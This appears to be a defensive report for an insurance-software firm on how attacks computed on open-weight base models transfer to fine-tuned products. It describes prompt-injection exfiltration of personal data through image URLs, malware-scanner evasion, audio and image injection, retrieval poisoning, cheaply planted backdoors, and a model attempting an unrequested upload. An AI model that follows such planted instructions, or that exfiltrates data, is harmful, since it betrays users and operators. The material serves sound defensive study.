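The figures are averages of three runs, some of which differed a lot. Success on the source model, Llama-3-8B, rose from 31.5% to 85.2%, about the same proportional increase as the average on the targets, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that the new attacks are better at crossing between models. When Yang and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, success grew faster on the targets than on the source, so those attacks probably did become more transferable.

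The targets differ far more from one another than the two averages do. Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which resisted Meade and colleagues' suffixes, are still among the hardest to defeat, but they are no longer immune. Tan and colleagues' method often worked on mismatched pairs too, which also suggests that unrelated models are safer from weak attacks than from strong ones.

The closed models in this test were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024. They were old when the results appeared, and OpenAI has released several generations since, so the 72% and 13.5% figures may not apply to closed models on sale in 2026.

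### Distillation as a second kind of kinship

Yang and colleagues' figures also cast some doubt on the idea that Vicuna's training explains the 2023 results. With ordinary GCG, GPT-3.5 was the easiest of the seven targets both for attacks computed on Llama-3-8B and for those computed on Llama-2-7B (57%). Unlike Vicuna, neither Llama model is known to be distilled from ChatGPT, so GPT-3.5 may just have been easy to attack.

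To test this properly, Zou and colleagues proposed distilling other closed models and checking whether attacks on the copies worked better on the originals. They found that suffixes computed on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's replies had the highest average success against a group of closed models, but that average doesn't show whether the suffixes worked especially well on Claude.

The better evidence comes from Angell and colleagues, who trained open "student" models on the harmless replies of other "teacher" models. They ran GCG on each student before and after this training. In all three pairs, the attacks computed after training worked better on the teacher than those computed before.

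Someone who can't identify Pellworth's base could try the same thing by collecting the assistant's replies and training an open model on them. This would be harder than in the experiment, which used replies to tens of thousands of varied instructions. Pellworth's assistant writes only about insurance claims, and sending so many requests from one account ought to attract attention.

Distillation probably links two models less closely than fine-tuning does. Meade and colleagues trained a student model on Llama-2-7B's replies, and it learned the teacher's refusals but not its resistance to attack. An attacker who used such a student as a stand-in for the teacher might find many inputs that work on the student but few that work on the teacher.

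### Changing the base, or retraining it heavily

Suppose Pellworth moves its assistant to a new base model from another company. Attacks already computed on the old base should become less useful, especially if they came from GCG, which did much worse in Tan and colleagues' tests when the bases didn't match. Stronger attacks would lose less of their effectiveness. The protection would also be weaker if both companies had trained their models on replies from the same third model, and Pellworth may be unable to find out whether they did.

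How well the new base resists attacks probably matters more than how unfamiliar it is to attackers. If Pellworth moved from a model like Llama-2-7B to one like Vicuna-7B, it could become easier to attack, even for people still using the old base. Once attackers identify the new base, they can compute inputs on it instead.

Attacks computed on the base model should succeed less often against a heavily retrained product than against a light fine-tune, but more often than against an unrelated model. As retraining removes more of what the product inherited from the base, the success rate should fall toward the rate for unrelated models, which can be close to zero or above 60% depending on the attack and the target.

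Retraining can also change how well the product resists attacks from any source. If it damages the base's safety training and the developer repairs this with a few hundred example refusals, the product may refuse every plainly worded harmful request and still be easy to break with an attack. Meade and colleagues saw this in a model trained to refuse in roughly that way, though their starting model had no safety training to damage.

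## Has this been shown on products in use?

Most of the success rates so far come from models that researchers fine-tuned or ran themselves. Several teams have also used open models to compute attacks that worked on commercial services. The best-documented case is a 2024 attack on two chatbots.

### Imprompter

In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to make two chatbots leak their users' personal details. They targeted Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, and ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot. The companies that made them had also published open-weight models.

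The leak relied on the chatbot's ability to show pictures in its replies. To show one, the chatbot writes the picture's web address, and the user's browser fetches the picture from there. Whoever runs the server at that address sees the whole address, including any extra text in it. Fu and colleagues looked for an input that would make the model pick out personal details from the conversation and write them into the address of a picture on the attacker's server. The picture was a single transparent pixel, so the reply looked empty to the user.

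A plain English instruction can do this, but a user who reads it may see what it is for. Fu and colleagues extended GCG to search for text that has the same effect but looks like gibberish. In their example, a job applicant finds the text on a prompt-sharing site, where someone has advertised it as a way to polish cover letters, and pastes it into the chat. An attacker could also plant the text in a web page or an email, but the tests on the two products used pasted text. Most searches on the open models used for these attacks took less than a day on one graphics processor.

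The main test used 25 conversations about job, visa and similar applications, with invented personal details. The last two columns count only the conversations in which the model produced a working image URL.

| Input | Where it ran | Produced a working address | Leaked items that were personal details | Personal details that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | Mistral's open model | 100% | 80% | 47% |
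| Computed | Le Chat | 100% | 70% | 41% |
| Plain English | Le Chat | 44% | 80% | 48% |
| Computed, first version | ChatGLM | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed, second version | ChatGLM | 92% | 35% | 63% |
| Plain English | ChatGLM | 40% | 89% | 48% |

The study's abstract gives the attack on Le Chat a success rate of "nearly 80%". This seems to be the 80% in the first row, which is the accuracy of what leaked from the open model, not the share of conversations that leaked. On Le Chat the accuracy was 70%, but this is an underestimate because the input also requested the subject of the conversation, which the scoring counts as a mistake. Each conversation contained about seven personal details, of which an attacker would have received roughly three.

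Fu and colleagues also tried to extract keywords from 98 everyday conversations. On Le Chat, the computed input produced a working address in 85% of the conversations, compared with 90% on the corresponding open model. On ChatGLM, it did so in 99%, compared with 90% on the corresponding open model. Because of daily usage limits, the researchers could try each conversation only once on the products.

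### Which weights were the products running?

Fu and colleagues computed the attacks on Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion weights, and GLM-4-9B, which has 9 billion. They didn't know exactly what the products ran, but inferred that it was something similar. This is plausible for Le Chat, since they list its model as Nemo and their inputs behaved much the same on the product as on the open copy.

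ChatGLM fits less well. The first version of the input made GLM-4-9B leak some personal details, but it made the product send only a fragment of the input's own text. With the second version, GLM-4-9B leaked 17% of the details and the product leaked 63%. Fu and colleagues came to suspect that ChatGLM ran a much larger and substantially different model. If so, the attack carried over from GLM-4-9B to a related model, but how closely related the two are is unknown.

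The researchers report testing each input only on the product that matched its open model. Both products accepted the same format for picture addresses, so the researchers could have tried the Mistral input on ChatGLM and the GLM input on Le Chat. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the attack gained from matching the open model to the product. The plain English instruction, which was written without using any model's weights, produced a working address in 40% or more of the conversations on both products.

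### How the vendors responded

Fu and colleagues reported the problem to Mistral on 9 September 2024. Mistral rated it medium severity and fixed it on 13 September by no longer displaying images from outside links. The researchers checked that the fix worked. Willison commented in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* that all chat interfaces should restrict images this way.

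They contacted the ChatGLM team on 18 September and had to try several channels before getting an answer. According to the security company Bitdefender, the team replied on 18 October that it had begun working on the problem.

Mistral's fix changed the application but, as far as the researchers report, not the model. The model might still write the address, but the browser would no longer fetch anything from it. The fix also stops plain English versions of the attack, so Mistral didn't need to know how anyone had produced the attack text.

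### Gmail's file-type model

The clearest confirmed case is Gmail's malware scanning rather than a chatbot. Thorough scanning is slow, so a small model called Magika first identifies each attachment's file type and helps send it to the right scanner. Google had published Magika, and Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) established in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that Gmail was using exactly the same weights. They worked at Google and Google DeepMind, so their finding is close to official confirmation.

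Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Nasr and colleagues adapted GCG to change at most 13 of those bytes and made Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats, while the files still worked normally. To measure how much the exact weights mattered, they also ran a simpler test that ignored whether the files still worked. Attacks that changed 10 bytes succeeded about 90% of the time on the model they were computed on and 35% of the time on a copy trained from a different random starting point.

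The 90% is the rate for fooling Magika, and the researchers did not measure how often malware would get through Gmail as a whole. As a proof of concept, they got a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, with Gmail's advance permission. They also had to get the file past several simpler checks, and their changes to it might stop some recipients' computers from opening it. Google has since changed the production model so that it no longer matches the public one, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks don't work on the new version.

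### Voice services from Microsoft and Mistral

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that process recordings. A user might ask such a model to transcribe a meeting without knowing that another participant has altered the audio. The researchers disguised the alteration as a slight echo and trained it to work whatever the user asked the model to do.

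Chen and colleagues used two open models, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini, to create attack recordings, which they sent to three commercial services. Two of the services had the same names as the open models. The third, Voxtral Small, has a different and much larger language model, but the researchers say it shares Voxtral Mini's audio encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers.

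| What the recording made the service do | Phi-4-Multimodal on Azure | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small (shared encoder only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as if it could not hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Give false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Take on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool, such as email | 58% | 65% | 41% |

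These rates overstate how often the attack works, because Chen and colleagues sent only recordings that had already worked on the open model. They also supplied the tools, so the unauthorised emails and downloads happened in a test set-up, not in a customer's account.

Judging by their names, the first two services may run the published weights with little or no change, but Chen and colleagues don't cite a statement from either vendor. If the weights are the same, it is surprising that about a quarter of the recordings failed. The services used a different format for presenting tools to the model, which could explain some of the failures.

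The Voxtral Small result is more interesting for Pellworth because it suggests that an attacker can have some success when the two models share only one part. The test didn't include a recording computed on a model with an unrelated encoder, which would have been a useful control. The closest comparison is *AudioJailbreak* (2025), which reports tests of audio from eight open models on the audio version of GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. None of the recordings worked in one setting, and 13–34% worked in another. But these were different attacks with different goals, so the comparison is weak evidence.

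Chen and colleagues reported the attacks to both companies.

### Images and search, where the link is a guess

For images, the suspected common part is CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI published in 2021 and that many open models have used since. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested images designed to make an AI agent ignore a price limit. Images computed on a single open model worked on GPT-4o 13–16% of the time. Those computed on two at once worked 41% of the time, and adding two more models raised this only to 45%. The paper suggests this is because the open models all resemble CLIP and the attack exploits what they have in common. In a direct test on encoders, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP and 39–52% of the time on three others.

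These results don't establish that OpenAI reused its own encoder in GPT-4o, though it would make sense for it to do so. Computing an attack image on two models at once could also raise its success rate on a third model that shares no parts with them. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* treats the encoder comparison as preliminary.

The idea has better support among open models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that altered images carried over well between models with similar encoders and poorly between those with dissimilar ones, even though all of them used the same language model. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jailbreaks failed to carry over even when the encoder was the same. The likely reason for the difference is that a jailbreak has to control what the language model writes, whereas the 2026 experiments counted any wrong description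 of the picture as a success. A wrong description can be enough for fraud. If Pellworth's assistant reads photographs, a claimant might want it to mistake a dented door for a wrecked car.

Other papers report images that closed models misread, again without confirming that those models share any part with the open models used to make the images. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims in its title success rates above 90% on three OpenAI models, and includes screenshots of misread images from the chat interfaces of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) extends the tests to GPT-5.4. However, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) says earlier methods carry over only weakly, because their attacks overfit the model used to compute them.

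Attacks on search work by planting a document that an embedding model places close to many users' questions. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), documents computed on one embedding model reached the top ten results for an average of 65% of questions on five other search systems. In 34–44% of cases, they also changed a language model's answer. The tests included commercial embedding models, but the researchers built the searchable collection themselves. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes a cheap attack that worked on eight embedding models, some open and some proprietary. Search may therefore be vulnerable even when the attacker doesn't have the embedding model it uses.

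### Do real attackers work this way?

Researchers carried out every attack in this section. Bitdefender wrote in 2024 that there was no evidence of criminals using Imprompter. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks on machine learning, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue. One of the paper's categories covers attacks by academics on real systems without malice, and Imprompter would belong there.

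The best-known statement of the sceptical view is "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with people in industry and could not identify a single real attacker who had used gradients. That was before any of the product tests above. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues made the slightly weaker claim that there are very few such cases. They say the usual explanation is that computing an attack is rarely the easiest way to get what the attacker wants.

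*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same claim about systems that detect network intrusions and adds two practical reasons. Attackers don't have these systems' gradients, and outsiders can't send them test queries. Neither reason is very reassuring for Pellworth, because anyone can compute gradients on its base model and a subscriber can send queries. The argument about easier methods is more reassuring.

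Imprompter's own results give that argument some support. When the task was to extract keywords, a plain English instruction produced a working address on Mistral's open model 86% of the time, four percentage points less often than the computed text. But an attacker can't rely on plain instructions, because on GLM-4-9B the plain instruction never worked, while the computed text worked 90% of the time. The picture trick was also already known. Willison (2023) described a hand-written version by Roman Samoilenko that worked on ChatGPT in April 2023. OpenAI began to address it that December by checking whether each image was safe to load, according to Willison's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023). The security firm PromptArmor later got HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chatbot, to leak data through pictures by placing an instruction in a web page. PromptArmor says it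 reported this in 2025 and received no reply.

A subscriber can also jailbreak a product with query-only methods such as PAIR. These methods may be less helpful for making a product misuse its tools. Fu and colleagues expect an input like theirs to be extremely hard to find through queries alone, since the model has to produce an exact format filled with details from the conversation.

Computing an attack makes most sense when easier methods work poorly. Nasr and colleagues argue that this was true of Gmail, because changing a few bytes is much less work than disguising malware by hand. A computed attack could also suit someone who gets only one try, such as a claimant who can post only one letter. Over all 25 conversations on Le Chat, the computed input extracted about twice as many personal details as the plain one (41% against 21%), mainly because it always produced a working address.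 Gibberish would also hide the instruction's purpose from the clerk, though a paragraph of it in a claim letter might look suspicious. The case for computing an attack is probably stronger with sound and pictures, because a person is much more likely to notice a spoken or printed instruction than an altered recording or image.

### Would anyone notice?

One reply to the sceptics is that we shouldn't expect to see evidence of these attacks. Attackers prepare them in private, and a vendor that later finds a strange input in its logs can't tell which model was used to compute it, or even whether it was computed at all. The lack of known cases therefore doesn't prove that there are none.

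After preparing the input, the attacker still has to send it to the product to do any harm. In Imprompter's case, the stolen details then have to travel to a server whose address appears in the model's reply. Computed inputs like these are also unusual enough to stand out. On a standard measure of how improbable text is to a language model, the input used on Le Chat scored about 7,500, compared with 110 for the plain English version. A vendor could search its logs for high scores, although they wouldn't prove an attack because some harmless machine-written prompts also score highly. The vendor would probably notice a large campaign before long, but could easily miss a few careful attacks.

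Another reply is that one successful input could work on every product built on the same base, so an attacker would need to search only once to reach many victims. The search takes only about a day on one processor, so the time saved matters less than the number of victims. A plain English instruction can also be reused, and it isn't tied to a particular base.

None of these studies tested the same input on several companies' fine-tuned versions of one model. Wherever the link between product and open model is confirmed or likely, the same company made both: Google for Gmail and Magika, Mistral for Le Chat and Voxtral, and Microsoft for Phi-4 on Azure. Pellworth, by contrast, fine-tuned another company's model. The evidence for products built that way still comes from the laboratory, although Cursor or Harvey could supply better evidence by testing their own products.

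## What can developers change in the model itself?

Pellworth chooses the base model and the training data, and decides when the assistant is ready to sell. All three decisions affect how many attacks on the public model also work on the product. Pellworth can also add filters around the model, but they don't remove the model's weaknesses.

### Choosing a base

A product can inherit its base's weaknesses, so Pellworth should compare safety tests before picking one. Base developers publish some, and so do governments. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, has evaluated DeepSeek's models. Scores from different testers are hard to compare, though, because the ranking depends on the attack. Tan and colleagues attacked their base models before any fine-tuning, with 100 harmful requests per model. These are the success rates for five of them:

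| Base model | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | PGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4% | 46% | 34% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% | 100% | 43% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 29% | 54% | 64% | 100% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 41% | 87% | 72% | 99% |

DeepSeek-7B looks about as safe as Llama-2-7B when tested only with GCG, but PAIR and AutoDAN defeat it far more often. PGP defeats all five models most of the time, so a model that resists a weaker attack may still fail against a stronger one. The PAIR results still matter to Pellworth because PAIR needs only queries, so any subscriber could use it.

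The base model's training data also makes a difference. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to remove dangerous material before training. Filtering out whole subjects has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, although one attempt with gpt-oss didn't work. A jailbreak can still succeed on a filtered model, but the answer is less useful to a criminal. Filtering doesn't help against a claimant who wants a payment approved, because approving a payment takes no dangerous knowledge.

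### Checking the download

Pellworth then has to make sure it gets the model it chose. In spring 2026 someone put a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI open-weight model that removes personal details from text, on Hugging Face. It reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), though the attackers may have inflated that number. Windows users who followed the fake copy's instructions installed software that stole data from their browsers and cryptocurrency wallets.

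In that case the harm came from a script supplied with the model, but a weight file can also be dangerous by itself. F5 Labs, a security research group quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, warns that files in Pickle, a common format, can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads them.

Base developers can sign their model files cryptographically so that users can detect fakes. The developer reduces the file to a short fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Pellworth recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If anyone has altered even one weight, the check fails. In joint guidance described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking the signature before testing how a model behaves, and recording a missing signature as an open risk.

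The signature proves only that this is the file the developer published. The developer, or an intruder in the developer's systems, could have put something harmful in it before it was signed.

### How hard is it to plant a backdoor?

One advantage of a backdoor over a transfer attack is that the attacker chooses the trigger in advance, and so doesn't have to search for an input and hope that it carries over.

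Several teams planted backdoors in open-weight models in 2026 to find out how difficult it is. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes doing so with a small Qwen model. Digital Trends reports an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe targeted the built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. Microsoft's researchers edited individual neurons, small units inside the network, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

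| Who planted it | Cost and scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ProjectDiscovery | About $8 and 2.5 hours for the main model, under $50 for the whole project | Leaked a project's credentials through a coding tool when the trigger appeared |
| Paxton-Fear | Ten poisoned training examples, under $100, about an hour | Wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on the machine |
| Pillar Security and Fujitsu | Changes to about 0.02% of the weights | A lasting backdoor |
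| Microsoft | Fewer than ten neurons, no retraining | An agent ran the attacker's command |

ProjectDiscovery's backdoor worked in all 50 tests that included the trigger, and the model behaved correctly in all 50 tests without it. In an earlier trial on a smaller model, poisoning 15 of 1,500 examples made the trigger work 75–98% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed at 99–100%. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise.

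All of these were demonstrations, and Microsoft has not seen attackers use its technique. But because such attacks cost little, a stranger's modified copy is still a poor choice of base. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many people, any of whom could add a backdoor. Pellworth can reduce that number by downloading directly from the original developer.

### Why tests can miss a backdoor

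A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary safety tests don't reveal the backdoor. In one of Microsoft's examples, the trigger is a change of date. Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. If it could be any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying a million every second would take about four years.

A backdoor's trigger can be a concept or a property of the input instead of a phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting the same backdoor in five models with a concept as the trigger, so there is no fixed text to search for. In an attack called MetaBackdoor, the trigger is the length of the input. A long conversation can set it off by accident, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026).

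Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for traces of backdoors inside a model. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, so the scanner extracts memorised text and checks whether any of it changes the model's internal behaviour in characteristic ways. An approximate version of a trigger often works, which also helps the scanner. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and Microsoft doesn't claim it catches every kind of backdoor. Because the scanner returns a list of suspicious phrases, it would probably struggle with a trigger that is a length or a concept.

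Odd behaviour doesn't prove that a backdoor exists. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, when asked to write a detection rule, had instead tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud address. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, distinguishes the confirmed attempt from the suspicion about its cause. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes replaying the moment 64 times, a method that can measure how often the model does something but not whether anyone trained it to.

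The most reliable check is to compare the weights with those of a clean original. Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while Microsoft's method of editing neurons makes large changes in a few places. A backdoor added by ordinary training, like ProjectDiscovery's, would be spread more widely and might not stand out. Pellworth also needs an original it can trust. If the base developer's own release contains the backdoor, there is no clean copy for comparison.

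### Does later fine-tuning remove it?

Pellworth may not be able to remove a backdoor hidden in the base model by training on its own clean letters. "MetaBackdoor", a paper from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, tested this kind of defense by retraining a compromised model extensively on an unrelated task. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. That figure describes one attack and doesn't predict the rate for Pellworth, but 40% would be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

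This is partly because each training step changes the weights that influenced the model's answer to the current example. If a few neurons respond only to the trigger, and no claim letter contains it, those neurons barely affect any answer, so training tends to leave them mostly unchanged.

Adapting a model can even activate a backdoor. BadBone, an attack on image models, stays inactive until the victim customises the model by prompt learning, a low-compute method that adjusts an added prompt. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026), the trigger worked 0.1% of the time before customisation, the same as on a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. Most of the compromised models passed six published defences. If language models can carry a backdoor like this, Pellworth would have to test the finished assistant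 as well as the downloaded model.

### Keeping the refusals

Even with a clean base model, Pellworth's fine-tuning can weaken refusals. One likely reason is that every training example shows a letter followed by a helpful reply, so training makes helpful openings more probable and never reinforces a refusal.

The damage ranged from almost none in Tan and colleagues' models to the loss of nearly half the refusals in one of Wang and colleagues' models. Pellworth's few thousand letters are closer in size to the datasets that did little harm, but dataset size may not explain the difference.

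Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance on the job intact, according to the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance. Pellworth might not notice the damage, because its assistant could still write excellent replies to claimants while refusing only half as many harmful requests as before.

The usual remedy is to mix some harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into the training data. Tan and colleagues added 1,000 such pairs, and their experiment measures whether the extra examples help against PGP. Because their models had lost hardly any refusals, the experiment doesn't show how many lost refusals Pellworth could recover, so Pellworth would have to measure that itself.

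Too many refusals in the training data can make the assistant refuse legitimate work. Claim letters describe arson, assault and poisoning, and an assistant that learned to refuse at those words would reject ordinary claims. Pellworth should therefore include harmless letters about crimes, with normal answers, alongside the refusals.

### Safety examples and circuit breakers

An assistant that refuses every plain request may still be easy to attack, so these defences need a separate test against inputs computed on the base. Tan and colleagues ran PGP against four of them. None of these attacks could query the product:

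| Defence | Versions of Llama-2-7B | Lowest and highest among eight bases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 63–89% | 76% |
| Safety examples | 66.6% | 52–75% | 65% |
| Intent training | 58.8% | 47–72% | 60% |
| Circuit breakers | 54.6% | 48–67% | 59% |
| PGP-Guard | 18.2% | 16–34% | 26% |

Safety examples lowered the average transfer success rate by 11 points. The effect ranged from 3 points on Llama-2-7B, which could be due to chance, to 20 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Intent training also uses 1,000 added examples, but teaches the model to work out what the user is trying to achieve before it answers. It worked better than safety examples on every base model.

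When a model starts to produce harmful text, its internal states tend to fall into recognisable patterns. Circuit breakers train the model so that these patterns are disrupted and it becomes incoherent instead of completing the answer. This should help against attacks that nobody has seen before, because the training targets the harmful output rather than the wording of the request. But on average, more than half of PGP's inputs still worked.

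These figures may overstate how well the first three defences work, because the attacker did not account for them. The methods are public, and so is the training data for circuit breakers. An attacker who suspected that Pellworth used circuit breakers could add them to a copy of the base model and search for inputs that defeat the modified copy.

### PGP-Guard

Tan and colleagues' own defence did much better. PGP-Guard changes how the weights are arranged before Pellworth begins fine-tuning, without changing the model's answers.

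It has two parts. Each layer calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called hidden units, and combines them into its output. PGP-Guard shuffles the hidden units and moves their weights to match, so the output stays the same. It also rescales parts of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to each other by multiplying lists of numbers. Take the lists (2, 3) and (4, 1):

2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11

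If Pellworth multiplies the first list by (10, 0.5) and divides the second by the same factors, the lists become (20, 1.5) and (0.4, 2):

20 × 0.4 + 1.5 × 2 = 11

Pellworth would pick the order and the factors at random, keep them secret and fine-tune as usual. Tan and colleagues argue that this stops attacks from carrying over, because the product is fine-tuned from a private arrangement that differs from the public one the attacker studies.

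That explanation has a serious problem, because before fine-tuning the rearranged model gives exactly the same answers as the public one, so every attack that works on the public model works on it too. The same was true of the three-weight model's twin, which stored its numbers in a different order and was fooled by the same input. The rearrangement doesn't even change the internal states that PGP reads, because the shuffling and rescaling cancel out before each layer passes on its result. Any protection must therefore arise during fine-tuning.

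Shuffling a model's weights before further training doesn't make the trained model behave differently. Standard training updates each weight by a rule that ignores the weight's position, so if a shuffled and an unshuffled copy train on the same data in the same order, the first ends up as a shuffled version of the second. Both give the same answers, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Rescaling can change what the model learns. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, 2 × 3 = 6, and a rescaled copy stores them as 20 × 0.3 = 6. If a training step raises every weight by 0.01, the original's output becomes 2.01 × 3.01 = 6.05, while the copy's becomes 20.01 × 0.31 = 6.20. Rescaling therefore has the same effect as using larger training steps for some weights than for others, which could carry the copy further from the base. But when Tan and colleagues varied the step size for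 all weights together, on one model, PGP worked about as well as before. For rescaling to weaken PGP in this way, uneven steps would have to behave quite differently from uniform ones.

PGP-Guard also reduces attack success more than cutting the link between a product and its base would explain. If it only cut that link, attacks computed on the product's own base should work about as well as attacks computed on an unrelated one. Without the defense, PGP attacks computed on an unrelated base often succeeded more than 60% of the time. Even inputs from Llama-2-13B, which carried over unusually badly, worked on models built on other bases about 37% of the time on average. With PGP-Guard, no base's average was above 34%, so the defense must also be protecting models in some other way.

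Perhaps the uneven training makes a model harder to attack from any direction. Or the rearranged models may not have been exact copies. All eight bases keep track of word order by rotating the numbers in the attention lists, two at a time, and rescaling cancels out only if both numbers in a pair get the same factor. Tan and colleagues' formulas leave out the rotation. If their code did too, each guarded model started out damaged, and a jailbreak could fail for that reason. Their quality checks rule out severe lasting damage. The error on ordinary test data was nearly the same with and without PGP-Guard, and accuracy in school mathematics rose from 28.3% to 29.3%. The share of valid code fell slightly, from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming dataset and from 100% to 96.1% on another.

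Researchers could test whether the protection depends on the secret by applying the shuffling and the rescaling separately, confirming that the model's answers are unchanged before training, and running attacks directly on the guarded weights. If direct attacks also failed more often than usual, the model would be harder to attack in general, and the secret would explain little of the protection. Tan and colleagues don't report these tests. They did let an attacker guess the secret at random and fine-tune stand-ins to match. The best of ten guesses averaged 30% on three base models, compared with about 25% for the ordinary attack on the same models. Each guess took about 12 hours of processor time.

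Nobody outside the group appears to have published a replication. PGP-Guard is cheap and seems to do little harm to the product, so Pellworth could reasonably try it. But it shouldn't rely on the published rates until it has confirmed them in its own tests.

### Testing before release

Pellworth can run those tests because it has everything an attacker has. It can download the base, compute attacks on it and try them on the assistant before any customer does. Tan and colleagues' experiments provide a workable pattern, and a few comparisons make the result easier to interpret:

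| What Pellworth sends to the assistant | What a high success rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Fine-tuning has weakened the refusals |
| Attacks computed on the base | The base's weaknesses have carried over |
| Attacks computed on an unrelated open model | The assistant is easy to attack, whatever its base |
| Attacks computed on the assistant itself | Someone who stole the weights could do serious harm |

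If the rates in the second and third rows are both 60%, moving to a less familiar base is unlikely to help much, and Pellworth needs a more robust model. If they are 60% and 5%, most of the danger comes from the shared base.

Pellworth should run the tests with the filters off as well as on, because a good filter could otherwise hide a weak model until an attacker gets past it. It should also use more than one attack method, for the reason shown in the comparison of base models.

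Small tests can understate the risk, because if none of 100 inputs works, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. With 300 inputs and no successes, it is probably below 1%. At Tan and colleagues' speeds for a 7-billion-weight model, 300 inputs would take about 15 hours with PGP and 50 with GCG. A larger base model would take longer, but a leak would hurt an insurance software company more than the extra testing would.

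Harmful requests from a research collection only test for attacks by the subscriber. To test for attacks by the claimant, Pellworth would need to give the assistant letters containing hidden instructions computed on the base model, then count how often it recommends a payment it shouldn't.

If the test results are bad, Pellworth should keep the assistant's training data free of most of the inputs that got past it. A model trained to refuse particular strings of text can remain vulnerable to new ones, and a test that reuses the same strings would then show an improvement that doesn't exist.

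Pellworth needs to repeat the tests, with newly computed inputs, whenever it changes the base model, the training data or the precision of the weights. It also needs to repeat them when researchers publish a stronger attack, even if the assistant hasn't changed. A company that had tested its version of Llama-2-7B only with GCG would have seen the transfer success rate almost triple when it switched to PGP.

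## How much do guardrail layers help?

If Pellworth's tests show that attacks computed on the base model still work against the assistant, the company can add protective layers around it. Some are meant to detect attacks, and others limit what an undetected attack can do.

### One letter, six layers

A clerk uploads a claim letter and asks Pellworth's assistant to draft a reply. The letter contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to recommend payment.

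An input filter first checks the request and the letter. It is usually a classifier, a model that labels text, here as "allow" or "block". The software then adds the system prompt, which might include a rule that letters are evidence and never instructions. The model still receives everything as one stream of tokens, so the system prompt reduces the chance that it follows the hidden line but can't rule it out.

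An output filter checks the model's draft answer, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. However, a recommendation to pay a claim looks the same whether the claim is sound or the claimant planted the recommendation.

If the assistant then asks to make the payment, ordinary software checks whether it has permission. Finally, a log records what happened.

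| Layer | What it sees | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Request and letter | Recognisable attacks, before the model runs | Attacks that look like ordinary text |
| System prompt | Nothing, since it only adds text | Some attempts to redirect the model | Attacks strong enough to override it |
| Model | Everything in the prompt | Requests it has learned to refuse | Attacks that carry over from the base |
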